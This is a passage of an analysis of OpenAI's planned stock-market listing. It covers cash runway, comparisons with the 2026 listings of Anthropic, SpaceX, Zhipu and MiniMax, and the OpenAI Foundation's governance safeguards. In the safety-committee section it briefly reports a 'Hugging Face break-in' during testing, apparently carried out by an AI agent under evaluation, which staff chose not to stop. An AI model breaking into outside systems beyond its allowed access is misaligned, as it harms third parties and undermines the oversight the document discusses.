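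Lenders to OpenAI's partners already seem more cautious. CoreWeave's 2031 bonds recently traded at 74 cents on the dollar. Someone who bought them at that price and was repaid in full would earn 6% or 7% a year from the discount, on top of the regular interest. CoreWeave would have to offer new lenders a similar return, and would probably try to pass some of the cost on to customers such as OpenAI.

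SoftBank still has to repay or replace its $40 billion bridge loan by March 2027, which may limit how much more it can invest in OpenAI.

OpenAI plans to use the bond markets, as Anthropic does. It could probably borrow tens of billions of dollars while it has plenty of cash, but lenders would mostly be betting that shareholders will keep putting money in. OpenAI could therefore use debt to delay a listing more easily than to replace one.

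### How many months the money covers

Cash burn is the best guide to how long OpenAI's money will last, because it leaves out the spending that customers already pay for. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, or about $3.3 billion a month.

On the cautious assumption that Amazon has paid only $15 billion and the autumn round has raised only $11 billion, OpenAI will start 2027 with about $78 billion:

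$25 billion at the start of 2026 + $98 billion received − $45 billion burned = $78 billion

At $3.3 billion a month, the $78 billion would last 23 months. But OpenAI expects to burn more in later years. In July, it planned for a total of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $5.4 billion a month. The $78 billion would then cover all of 2027 and seven months of 2028, or 19 months.

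| Money available at the start of 2027 | Amount | Months at the 2027 rate | Months if burn rises from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money OpenAI has probably received | $78 billion | 23 | 19 |
| The same, plus the other $9 billion of the autumn round | $87 billion | 26 | 21 |
| Both of these, plus Amazon's $35 billion | $122 billion | 37 | 27 |
| Reported September balance, plus the $11 billion, minus a quarter of the year's burn | About $100 billion | 30 | 23 |

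All these estimates depend on OpenAI roughly tripling its revenue to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed as planned, the company would burn $75 billion, and the $78 billion would last just over a year. In practice, OpenAI would spend less on running its models if fewer people used them, and it could delay some training. But its long contracts for computing power would be harder to cut.

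Even with all of Amazon's money, OpenAI would still have to find roughly $120 billion by 2030. That is six times what it is trying to raise this autumn and about as much as it raised in March. Private investors could provide it, but probably only if a few very large companies each invested tens of billions of dollars, as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank did. Other investors put in $12 billion in March, and a group that again included SoftBank had put in $11 billion by early November, so the other investors don't seem able or willing to fill the gap at these valuations.

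On the cautious estimate, OpenAI would run out of cash around the end of July 2028, more than a year after its planned listing. It could call off an offering in the first half of 2027 if the price were poor and try again later. But few companies let their cash run so low, because suppliers and lenders would demand tougher terms. If OpenAI wants to keep enough cash to last a full year, it will need new money by about the end of July 2027, just after its planned listing period.

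## How the shares of listed AI developers have fared

OpenAI will probably need new money at about the time it plans to list, so it matters what the public will pay for shares in an AI developer. Four other developers listed before it in 2026. Shares in all four rose on their first day of trading, but those of SpaceX and Anthropic fell below their offer prices within two months.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax | SpaceX | Anthropic |
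|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January | 9 January | 12 June | 19 November |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 | $135 | $83 |
| Money raised at first | About $560 million | About $620 million | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation at the offer price | About $6.6 billion | About $6.5 billion | About $1.8 trillion | About $1.5 trillion, fully diluted |
| Revenue in the prospectus | About $27 million (first half of 2025) | $53 million (first nine months of 2025) | $18.7 billion (2025) | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) |
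| Net loss in the same period | About $330 million | $512 million | $4.9 billion | $80.7 billion, mostly non-cash |
| First-day rise at the close | 13% | 109% | 19% | 17% |
| Later price | Several times the offer price (late February) | Several times the offer price (late February) | Below $135 (5 August) | $114.44 (4 December) |

### Anthropic's first two weeks

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then set the price at $83 on the evening of 18 November. They opened the next morning at $111.50, 34% above that price, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed that day at $97.17 and soon fell below the offer price. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, a Korean analysis of the listing, gives a low of $73.85 and a close of $82.79 on 25 November. A week later the shares closed at $111.78. On 4 December they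 reached a record $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

At $114.44, the shares were 38% above the offer price but less than 3% above the opening price. Nine days earlier, they had been a third below the opening price.

Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion, depending on what they count. The first 980 million shares brought in $81.3 billion, and the banks' option for extra shares lifted this to $93.5 billion. Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, which brings the total to the $119.5 billion reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

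Anthropic's valuation is also easy to misread. The $1.5 trillion at the offer price is fully diluted, and the 13.4 billion issued shares were worth only about $1.1 trillion. On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) reported a market value of $1.57 trillion at a share price of about $119, evidently counting only issued shares. Comparing the two headline figures therefore suggests a 5% gain since the offering, when the share price had risen 43%.

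*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. By the end of September, the loss had reached $104 billion. Mowshowitz explains that most of the first-half loss came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. If a company owes $10 billion on such notes and the shares they convert into become worth $50 billion, it books a $40 billion loss without paying anyone. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

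OpenAI recorded a similar non-cash loss in 2025. Investors paid more than the original price range for Anthropic's shares despite its loss, so this kind of loss need not deter them. However, Anthropic's underlying business was close to breaking even, while OpenAI's is not.

Professional estimates of Anthropic's value differ widely. In October, the research firm New Constructs thought it might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reported. The investment bank Canaccord set a target of $135 a share (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). That implies a fully diluted valuation of about $2.4 trillion, 17 times the low estimate.

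### SpaceX's AI business

SpaceX shares opened at $150 and ended their first day 19% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Brown's *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that the shares later passed $225 but had fallen below $135 by early August. Someone who bought at the peak had lost more than 40% in less than eight weeks.

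Buyers of SpaceX shares were mostly paying for rockets and satellites. Tunguz breaks down the company's 2025 results by business, and multiplying each business's revenue by its operating margin gives roughly its profit or loss.

| SpaceX business, 2025 | Revenue | Operating margin | Approximate operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellite internet | $11.4 billion | 39% | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
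| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | −16% | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including the social network X | $3.2 billion | −199% | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |

Together these come to a loss of about $2.6 billion, the same as the operating loss in Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Without its AI business, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of almost $4 billion. AI accounted for 17% of its revenue and 61% of its capital spending. The company's losses then widened to $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026).

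SpaceX's AI business has no separate market price. When SpaceX bought xAI in February, the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and the rest of the company at about $1 trillion. If investors in June valued the businesses in the same proportions, they put the AI business at roughly $360 billion, more than 110 times its 2025 revenue. But Musk controlled both companies in February, so no independent buyer had agreed to those valuations.

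SpaceX's AI business has also changed since 2025, and now earns much of its revenue by renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic, a rival developer. Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI division's total revenue in 2025. SpaceX's share price is therefore weak evidence of what investors would pay for OpenAI, though the fall in that price in June influenced OpenAI's decision to wait.

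### Two small listings in Hong Kong

Zhipu sells AI models mainly to Chinese businesses and public bodies, while MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer apps used outside China. Both were losing at least about ten times their revenue when they listed. Investors still bought shares at prices that valued Zhipu at more than 100 times its annual revenue and MiniMax at about 90 times. MiniMax's shares then doubled in a day.

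These prices show that some investors will accept heavier losses, relative to revenue, than OpenAI's. But the two companies together raised about $1.2 billion, 2% of the $60 billion that OpenAI has considered raising. A few enthusiastic funds can buy all of an offering that small. Hong Kong listings also often rely on cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy a fixed amount and usually hold it for six months, so fewer shares trade at first. In January, investors who wanted shares in a company that mainly develops AI models had almost nothing else to buy.

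### Few shares at first, many more later

SpaceX sold about 4% of its shares in June. Anthropic sold 8.4% of its issued shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A company's float is the shares that investors can freely trade, and a small float can raise the share price even if nobody changes their opinion of the company.

Suppose 100 investors can each afford 1% of a company, and their estimates of its value are spread evenly from $50 to $150 a share. If only 6% of the shares trade, the six most optimistic investors can buy them all, and the price settles near $144. If 20% trade, less optimistic investors have to buy too, and the price falls to about $130.

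Pessimists could correct this by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But shares are hard to borrow when few are trading. Edward Miller described the effect in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), and it suggests that the first prices of SpaceX and Anthropic shares were somewhat too high.

More shares can then be sold as lock-ups expire. Anthropic's schedule is unusual because it let employees, directors and officers other than the founders sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Existing shareholders sold only 2% of the shares in the offering, excluding any they sold later on the exchange.

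| When Anthropic's shareholders may sell | Additional shares | Total that could trade |
|---|---|---|
| Offering, including the banks' option | 1,127 million | 1.13 billion |
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
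| Just after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | About 4.5 billion |
| By 17 May 2027 | 3 billion | About 7.5 billion |

The dates up to the 2026 results come from MarketWatch's reading of the final prospectus, and Lee is the source for the May release. Michael Kramer, a fund manager and MarketWatch columnist, expects this supply to put downward pressure on the price, since prices generally fall when more is for sale.

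Kramer's argument is reasonable, but buyers know when lock-ups end and can allow for it. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, 2001) found that shares dropped by an average of only about 1.5% around the end of a lock-up. Those companies were far smaller than Anthropic, though, and billions of shares may be harder for the market to absorb. SpaceX's shares had already fallen below the offer price by 5 August, the day before a release that could more than quadruple its float, and investors may have been selling ahead of it.

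### Buyers who don't haggle over the price

An offering price is most informative when buyers have compared it with other investments and could have refused. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). On the original 980 million shares, that comes to up to about $16 billion. Small investors don't usually negotiate with the banks, and some sell within days to take the first-day gain. Their orders therefore add to demand without showing how long it will last.

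SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that the company reserved up to 5% of its shares for employees and people its executives chose. Suppliers, who also profit from Anthropic's spending, provided 22% of its $119.5 billion.

Index funds must buy whatever joins their index. A newly listed company used to wait months, usually until the yearly review in December, to join the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Under rules Nasdaq introduced in May 2026, a company large enough to rank among the top 40 members can join after 15 trading days. The same rules reduce the weight of companies with a small float.

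By that count, Anthropic qualifies around 10 December, a few days before its first lock-up release with a set date. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggested that joining the index could push the shares up further. If funds holding $600 billion copied the index and Anthropic made up 1% of it, they would have to buy $6 billion of its shares. That is about 52 million shares at $114.44 each, or nearly 5% of those sold in the offering. Other traders know the date and can buy first, which may explain part of the rise since late November. If so, some of that rise could reverse once the funds have finished buying.

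OpenAI would benefit from the same rule if it listed on Nasdaq. The S&P 500, which many more funds follow, has traditionally required a year of trading and a profit over the latest four quarters. Under those requirements, OpenAI's losses would keep it out for years, so it could not rely on those funds to support its share price.

### A falling market

AI shares were already dropping when Anthropic went public. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). Investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and what it would earn, Reuters wrote in *Gathering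 AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026).

Investors hoped Anthropic's debut would help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Nasdaq Composite rose more than 1% that morning, but that the main US indexes had reached seven-month lows by the end of the day. Altman told Semafor the same week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. A week later, Anthropic's shares were trading below $83, which was hard to reconcile with his claim.

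Anthropic's shares have sometimes moved in the opposite direction to other AI shares. On 23 November they fell while AI infrastructure shares jumped, according to *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026), which pointed to the company's governance and the coming supply of shares. On 3 December they rose more than 6% while Nvidia's fell. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December, close to its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026). Anthropic's shares were still far above their offer price that morning.

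Public investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares despite the poor market, so the market alone can't explain why OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion privately. Investors may have preferred Anthropic's finances, or wanted shares they could sell the next day.

### New listings in the long run

Two weeks of trading, or even six months, reveal little about whether buyers paid a fair price. *Initial Public Offerings*, a regularly updated set of statistics by the University of Florida finance professor Jay Ritter, covers returns on thousands of US listings since 1980. On average, shares rose about 19% on their first day. SpaceX and Anthropic were close to that average, rising 19% and 17%.

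Over the next three years, investors who bought at the first day's closing price earned an average total return of about 18%, roughly 19 percentage points less than the market. Those who received shares at the offer price also collected the first-day gain, so they earned about 40% and roughly kept up with the market. Small investors rarely get many shares at the offer price in the most popular offerings, and often buy from other investors once trading starts.

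Shares in loss-making companies have done worse than shares in profitable ones, but many of the loss-makers in Ritter's data were tiny. Companies with large sales have stayed much closer to the market. OpenAI makes losses, but its sales are far above those of most companies in the large-sales group, so neither group's average fits it well.

Timing has mattered more than either. Companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dotcom boom, rose about 65% on average on their first day and then lost roughly half their value in three years. First-day gains in 2026 have been far smaller, at least in the United States. That is mildly reassuring, though a small gain can also mean that the company had already sold its shares at full price.

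Individual results vary widely too. Facebook listed at $38 in May 2012 and had fallen by more than half by September, but it traded at about $80 three years after the offering. Uber, which was losing money when it listed at $45 in 2019, traded at about half that price three years later. The price after two weeks would not have helped a long-term investor much in either case.

### What this means for OpenAI's price

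Public investors bought $75 billion of SpaceX shares and $93.5 billion of Anthropic shares within six months, so they could probably find $60 billion for OpenAI. Those purchases do not show what price they would pay for OpenAI's shares.

OpenAI's bankers will probably start from Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue. The result depends on which day's share price they use and whether they count OpenAI's partner sales by OpenAI's method or Anthropic's. All the figures below use third-quarter revenue scaled up to a full year.

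| Anthropic's share price | Fully diluted valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue | OpenAI at the same ratio, own method | OpenAI at the same ratio, Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $1.33 trillion | 20 | $790 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $885 billion | $1.24 trillion |
| $114.44 (4 December) | $2.07 trillion | 30 | $1.22 trillion | $1.71 trillion |

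Under OpenAI's own method of counting, this comparison supports a $1 trillion valuation only while Anthropic trades above about $94. Under Anthropic's method, the threshold is about $67, which is lower than the shares have ever fallen. Both thresholds assume that investors would value a dollar of OpenAI's revenue as highly as a dollar of Anthropic's, which is generous to OpenAI because its losses are much larger. If investors valued OpenAI's revenue 20% lower, Anthropic would have to trade at about $118 to support $1 trillion under OpenAI's method, which it has done only briefly.

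Anthropic's fully diluted valuation rose by about $900 billion between its low on 25 November and its high on 4 December, nearly as much as the valuation of up to $1 trillion that OpenAI has been hoping for. If a company sets its listing price on a single evening, choosing a different week could raise or lower its valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

If OpenAI goes public in late May or June 2027, around 7.5 billion Anthropic shares could be free to trade by then, more than six times as many as were sold in Anthropic's offering. If Anthropic's share price held up with that many shares available, it would be a much more reliable guide for OpenAI than today's price. The extra shares could also hurt OpenAI, because investors who want to own an AI developer will be able to buy as much of Anthropic as they like.

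## What would bind OpenAI to its mission after a listing

People who buy OpenAI's shares in 2027 will have almost no say in who runs the company. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI agreed to these safeguards in October 2025 in a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and nothing in the published terms ends them when the company lists. But most of the safeguards work only if the Foundation is willing to use its powers.

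### Why two states had a say

A US charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so both states could have challenged the reorganization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

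In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a much weaker arrangement, in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would focus on grants for health care, education and science. It dropped this plan in May 2025 under pressure from both states, and in a letter that month it assured California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025).

The terms are in a memorandum between the nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025) and in a similar statement from Delaware. Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a loss for the charitable mission but much better than the original plan.

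The California memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes. The company that builds the models is not a party, so California would probably have to sue the Foundation, which could then use its own powers over the company. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that both states have reserved the right to go to court.

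| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | What could end or weaken it | Effect of new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes directors | The Foundation; the attorneys general, through charity law | The Foundation gives up its special shares | None on appointments; other owners can remove directors slightly more easily |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation; the attorneys general | The Foundation and the company change their contract | None |
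| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | The Foundation and probably other shareholders; the attorneys general, indirectly | An amendment that the Foundation approves | None |
| Directors balance profit with the public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough holding | An amendment that the Foundation approves | More owners may qualify to sue |

### Control without a majority of the shares

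The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them, regardless of how much of the company it owns.

If the March round cut the Foundation's 26% stake to about 22%, raising $60 billion in a listing at a $1 trillion valuation would reduce it to about 21%. The Foundation could appoint every director even if its stake fell to 1%.

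Dilution weakens the Foundation's hold on the directors it has appointed. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which sets out shareholders' rights, also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If that means two-thirds of all shares, removing a director without the Foundation's votes would have taken 90% of the other shares in October 2025. With the Foundation's stake at 21%, it would take 84%. Shareholders could therefore punish a director for putting the mission first, but they can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements.

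A listing might make such a vote harder to win, since many small shareholders never vote. But large institutions usually do, and they could still vote together against a director.

The memorandum with the California Attorney General also gives the Foundation a veto over six kinds of decision. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or change its certificate in ways that would particularly harm the Class N holder. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that carry a vote on electing directors, though it may issue Class B shares to pay for acquisitions without approval. OpenAI would therefore need the Foundation's consent to sell public shares that carried such a vote.

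The Foundation's board can, however, give up the Class N shares at any time, which would end the veto rights. It must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. The state's attorney general can't veto such a step but could ask a court to stop it. An ordinary listing is none of these, so OpenAI could probably go public without giving this notice if it left the Class N rights unchanged. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of a broader category, significant changes in governance.

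Stock exchanges generally accept special voting shares that a company created before it listed, so OpenAI should not need to abolish Class N. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive the offering.

### A charity that gains from a higher share price

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI may make it less willing to use its control. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the Foundation $14 billion on its equity alone, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave in grants that year.

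The Foundation also has a warrant that gives it extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or almost 17% a year. A valuation of $5 trillion might not be enough, because the condition applies to the price of each share and OpenAI keeps issuing new ones. Since October 2025, OpenAI's valuation has risen two and a half times, but its share price has only roughly doubled.

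OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the Foundation's financial interest in the company as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the safety committee towards releasing models. The concern is reasonable, although a serious accident could destroy the warrant's value over its 15 years, which also gives the Foundation a reason to be cautious. A charity that expects to spend most of its money on good causes can also convince itself that a higher share price serves its mission.

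### A committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or hold it back, even if the model has met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

The committee's power comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. New shareholders get no right to change the contract, but the Foundation and the company can change it. They must promptly send any important amendment to California's attorney general and give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. The 21-day notice rule doesn't cover these changes. The contract is therefore easier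 to weaken than the Class N rights, particularly since nine people sit on both boards.

The committee has formally asked for a delay twice, and its requests for more data have held up other models, according to Kolter's testimony in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, as reported by Not For Private Gain. Kolter also said there had been no pushback. Which models were delayed, and for how long, is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether the committee prevented a serious danger or asked for a few more days of testing.

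The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before there was any release to stop. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened if it had known. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether anyone told the committee, or of any staff working full time for it. A few part-time directors can decide on a release that executives bring to them, but they are unlikely to notice a problem in one of many internal tests.

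OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. It also hasn't explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The category clearly includes delaying a model that can hack into power stations, but it may not include signing a military contract or cutting the budget for safety research.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, provides a check that doesn't depend on the Foundation. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can face penalties for breaking it. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain describes as weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the new document omits the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. If that reading is right, the state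 can enforce only the weaker promises.

### When directors may not think about money

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes much further than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations. Directors of these corporations have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation creates one, as Not For Private Gain explained in an earlier letter to the attorneys general. OpenAI's certificate creates that duty for safety matters.

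In the power station example, a three-month delay cost shareholders $50 billion on paper. Directors of an ordinary company could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's would have to ignore it and decide only whether releasing the model would serve the mission.

The rule probably protects cautious directors better than it restrains reckless ones. A shareholder who sued over the delay would probably have a weak case, having bought shares in a company whose certificate required directors to disregard the loss. Proving that directors had released a model for money would be hard, because they could argue that wide access to AI also serves the mission. A court would need minutes or messages showing what they had considered, which is why Not For Private Gain recommends that the safety committee record its reasons when it makes each decision.

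The Foundation could enforce the rule by suing as a shareholder or by replacing the directors. Other shareholders could probably sue too, though few would want to enforce a rule that requires directors to ignore shareholders' returns. They would have more reason to sue after an accident that had hurt the share price. Members of the public can't sue under the rule, but an attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors for failing to protect its mission.

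A majority of shareholders cannot remove the rule without the Foundation's written approval. Delaware courts do not seem to have ruled on a clause quite like it, so it is uncertain whether they would enforce it.

### The duty to balance, and who can sue over it

For most other decisions, such as pricing or advertising, Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Not For Private Gain criticizes applying this looser duty to lobbying, where profit and the mission could easily conflict.

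Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that a sensible person could approve. Few decisions would fail that test. If the company's certificate of incorporation includes the usual limit on directors' liability, a shareholder who won a lawsuit over the duty would normally get a court order rather than damages from the directors.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the company's other obligations. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, they must own at least 2% of the shares, individually or as a group. Once a company lists on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

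A listing would therefore allow many more of OpenAI's owners to sue. At the latest private valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2% holding costs $25 billion, so only a few investors could own one. After a listing, a pension fund with $2 million of shares could sue, as could 200 people together with $10,000 each. The same rule already applies to Anthropic, where about 17,500 shares would have been enough at the price on 4 December 2026.

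A charity might buy $2 million of shares and use this right to claim in court that OpenAI was neglecting the public, while a hedge fund might use it to claim that OpenAI was neglecting profit. Either would probably lose, because directors can satisfy the duty so easily. But even a losing case can force a company to hand over internal documents if it gets past the early stages.

By default, Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to shareholders on that benefit only every two years, and the company needn't publish the report. But the attorneys general required OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. Delaware also lets most companies drop their public benefit status by an ordinary majority vote, but OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval.

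### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission as a former donor who had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. He argued that they had taken money meant for a charity and used it to build a business for private gain.

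Musk's case ended in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. Time limits for such claims usually start when a person learns of the harm, or should have learned of it, so the jury had to decide when Musk knew enough to sue rather than whether he was right.

The verdict did not settle whether Musk's donations came with legally binding conditions, whether OpenAI's leaders broke them when they built the for-profit business, or whether the 2025 structure protects the mission well enough. An appeal court could reopen these questions by overturning the finding on timing.

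The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict doesn't prevent them from suing. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many claims over charitable assets, far longer than Musk had. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests it is willing to take OpenAI to court. But voters in both states elect their attorneys general, and a future one may care less about a predecessor's deal.

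### Almost the same people on both boards

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When the reorganization took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If those directors mainly favour the company, their power to hire and fire its board means little, because they would be supervising themselves.

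Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the safety committee to be more independent, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

OpenAI says on its website that the boards overlap to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This makes some sense, since directors who attend the company's meetings learn about problems sooner than outsiders would, and two hostile boards could leave nobody clearly in charge during an emergency. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the directors still owe duties to two organizations whose interests can conflict.

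The agreement with California is meant to manage the conflict. It requires directors on both boards to take yearly training in their duties, partly from the company's own compliance officer. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, though the company's board decides who counts as independent. This requirement matters more after a listing, because US exchanges normally exempt a company from their own rule requiring a majority of independent directors if one owner elects most of its board.

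Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their companies are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. They add little independence from the business, though they may be excellent at preparing a listing.

OpenAI also had to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum. But Christiano may have more influence than one seat in 11 would give him, because he also joined the much smaller safety committee.

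In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard while the committee's contract and decisions remain secret.

Testimony from the Musk trial supports both sides. Kolter's delays show that the Foundation has sometimes overruled the company's plans, which weakens Weissman's claim. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety", even though the Foundation's main legal power is to supervise the company's safety decisions.

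The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors forced it to take him back within days. This is the best evidence that legal control can fail, and no clause in the 2025 agreements would prevent it from happening again. After a listing, the board would also have to make such a decision while the share price moved by the minute.

### Anthropic's trust and Musk's votes

Anthropic and SpaceX also limit what public shareholders can decide. In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

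Anthropic's founders have another class of shares, called Class F. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that these shares will let the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The trust takes charge once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz expects it to be good at corporate governance but doesn't see it as an AI safety body.

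Musk controls SpaceX through shares that carry ten votes each, while those sold to the public carry one. With this structure, a founder who owns 40% of a company in ten-vote shares has 87% of the votes if everyone else holds one-vote shares. If the company then issued enough new one-vote shares to cut the founder's ownership to 30%, the founder would still have 81% of the votes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
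|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most power over the board | The Foundation | The founders, and later the trust | Musk |
| Does that person or body profit from a higher share price? | Yes, through its stake and warrant | The founders do; the trustees don't | Yes |
| Must directors weigh a public benefit? | Yes, and only the mission on safety | Yes | No |
| Does charity law give a state extra oversight? | Yes | No | No |

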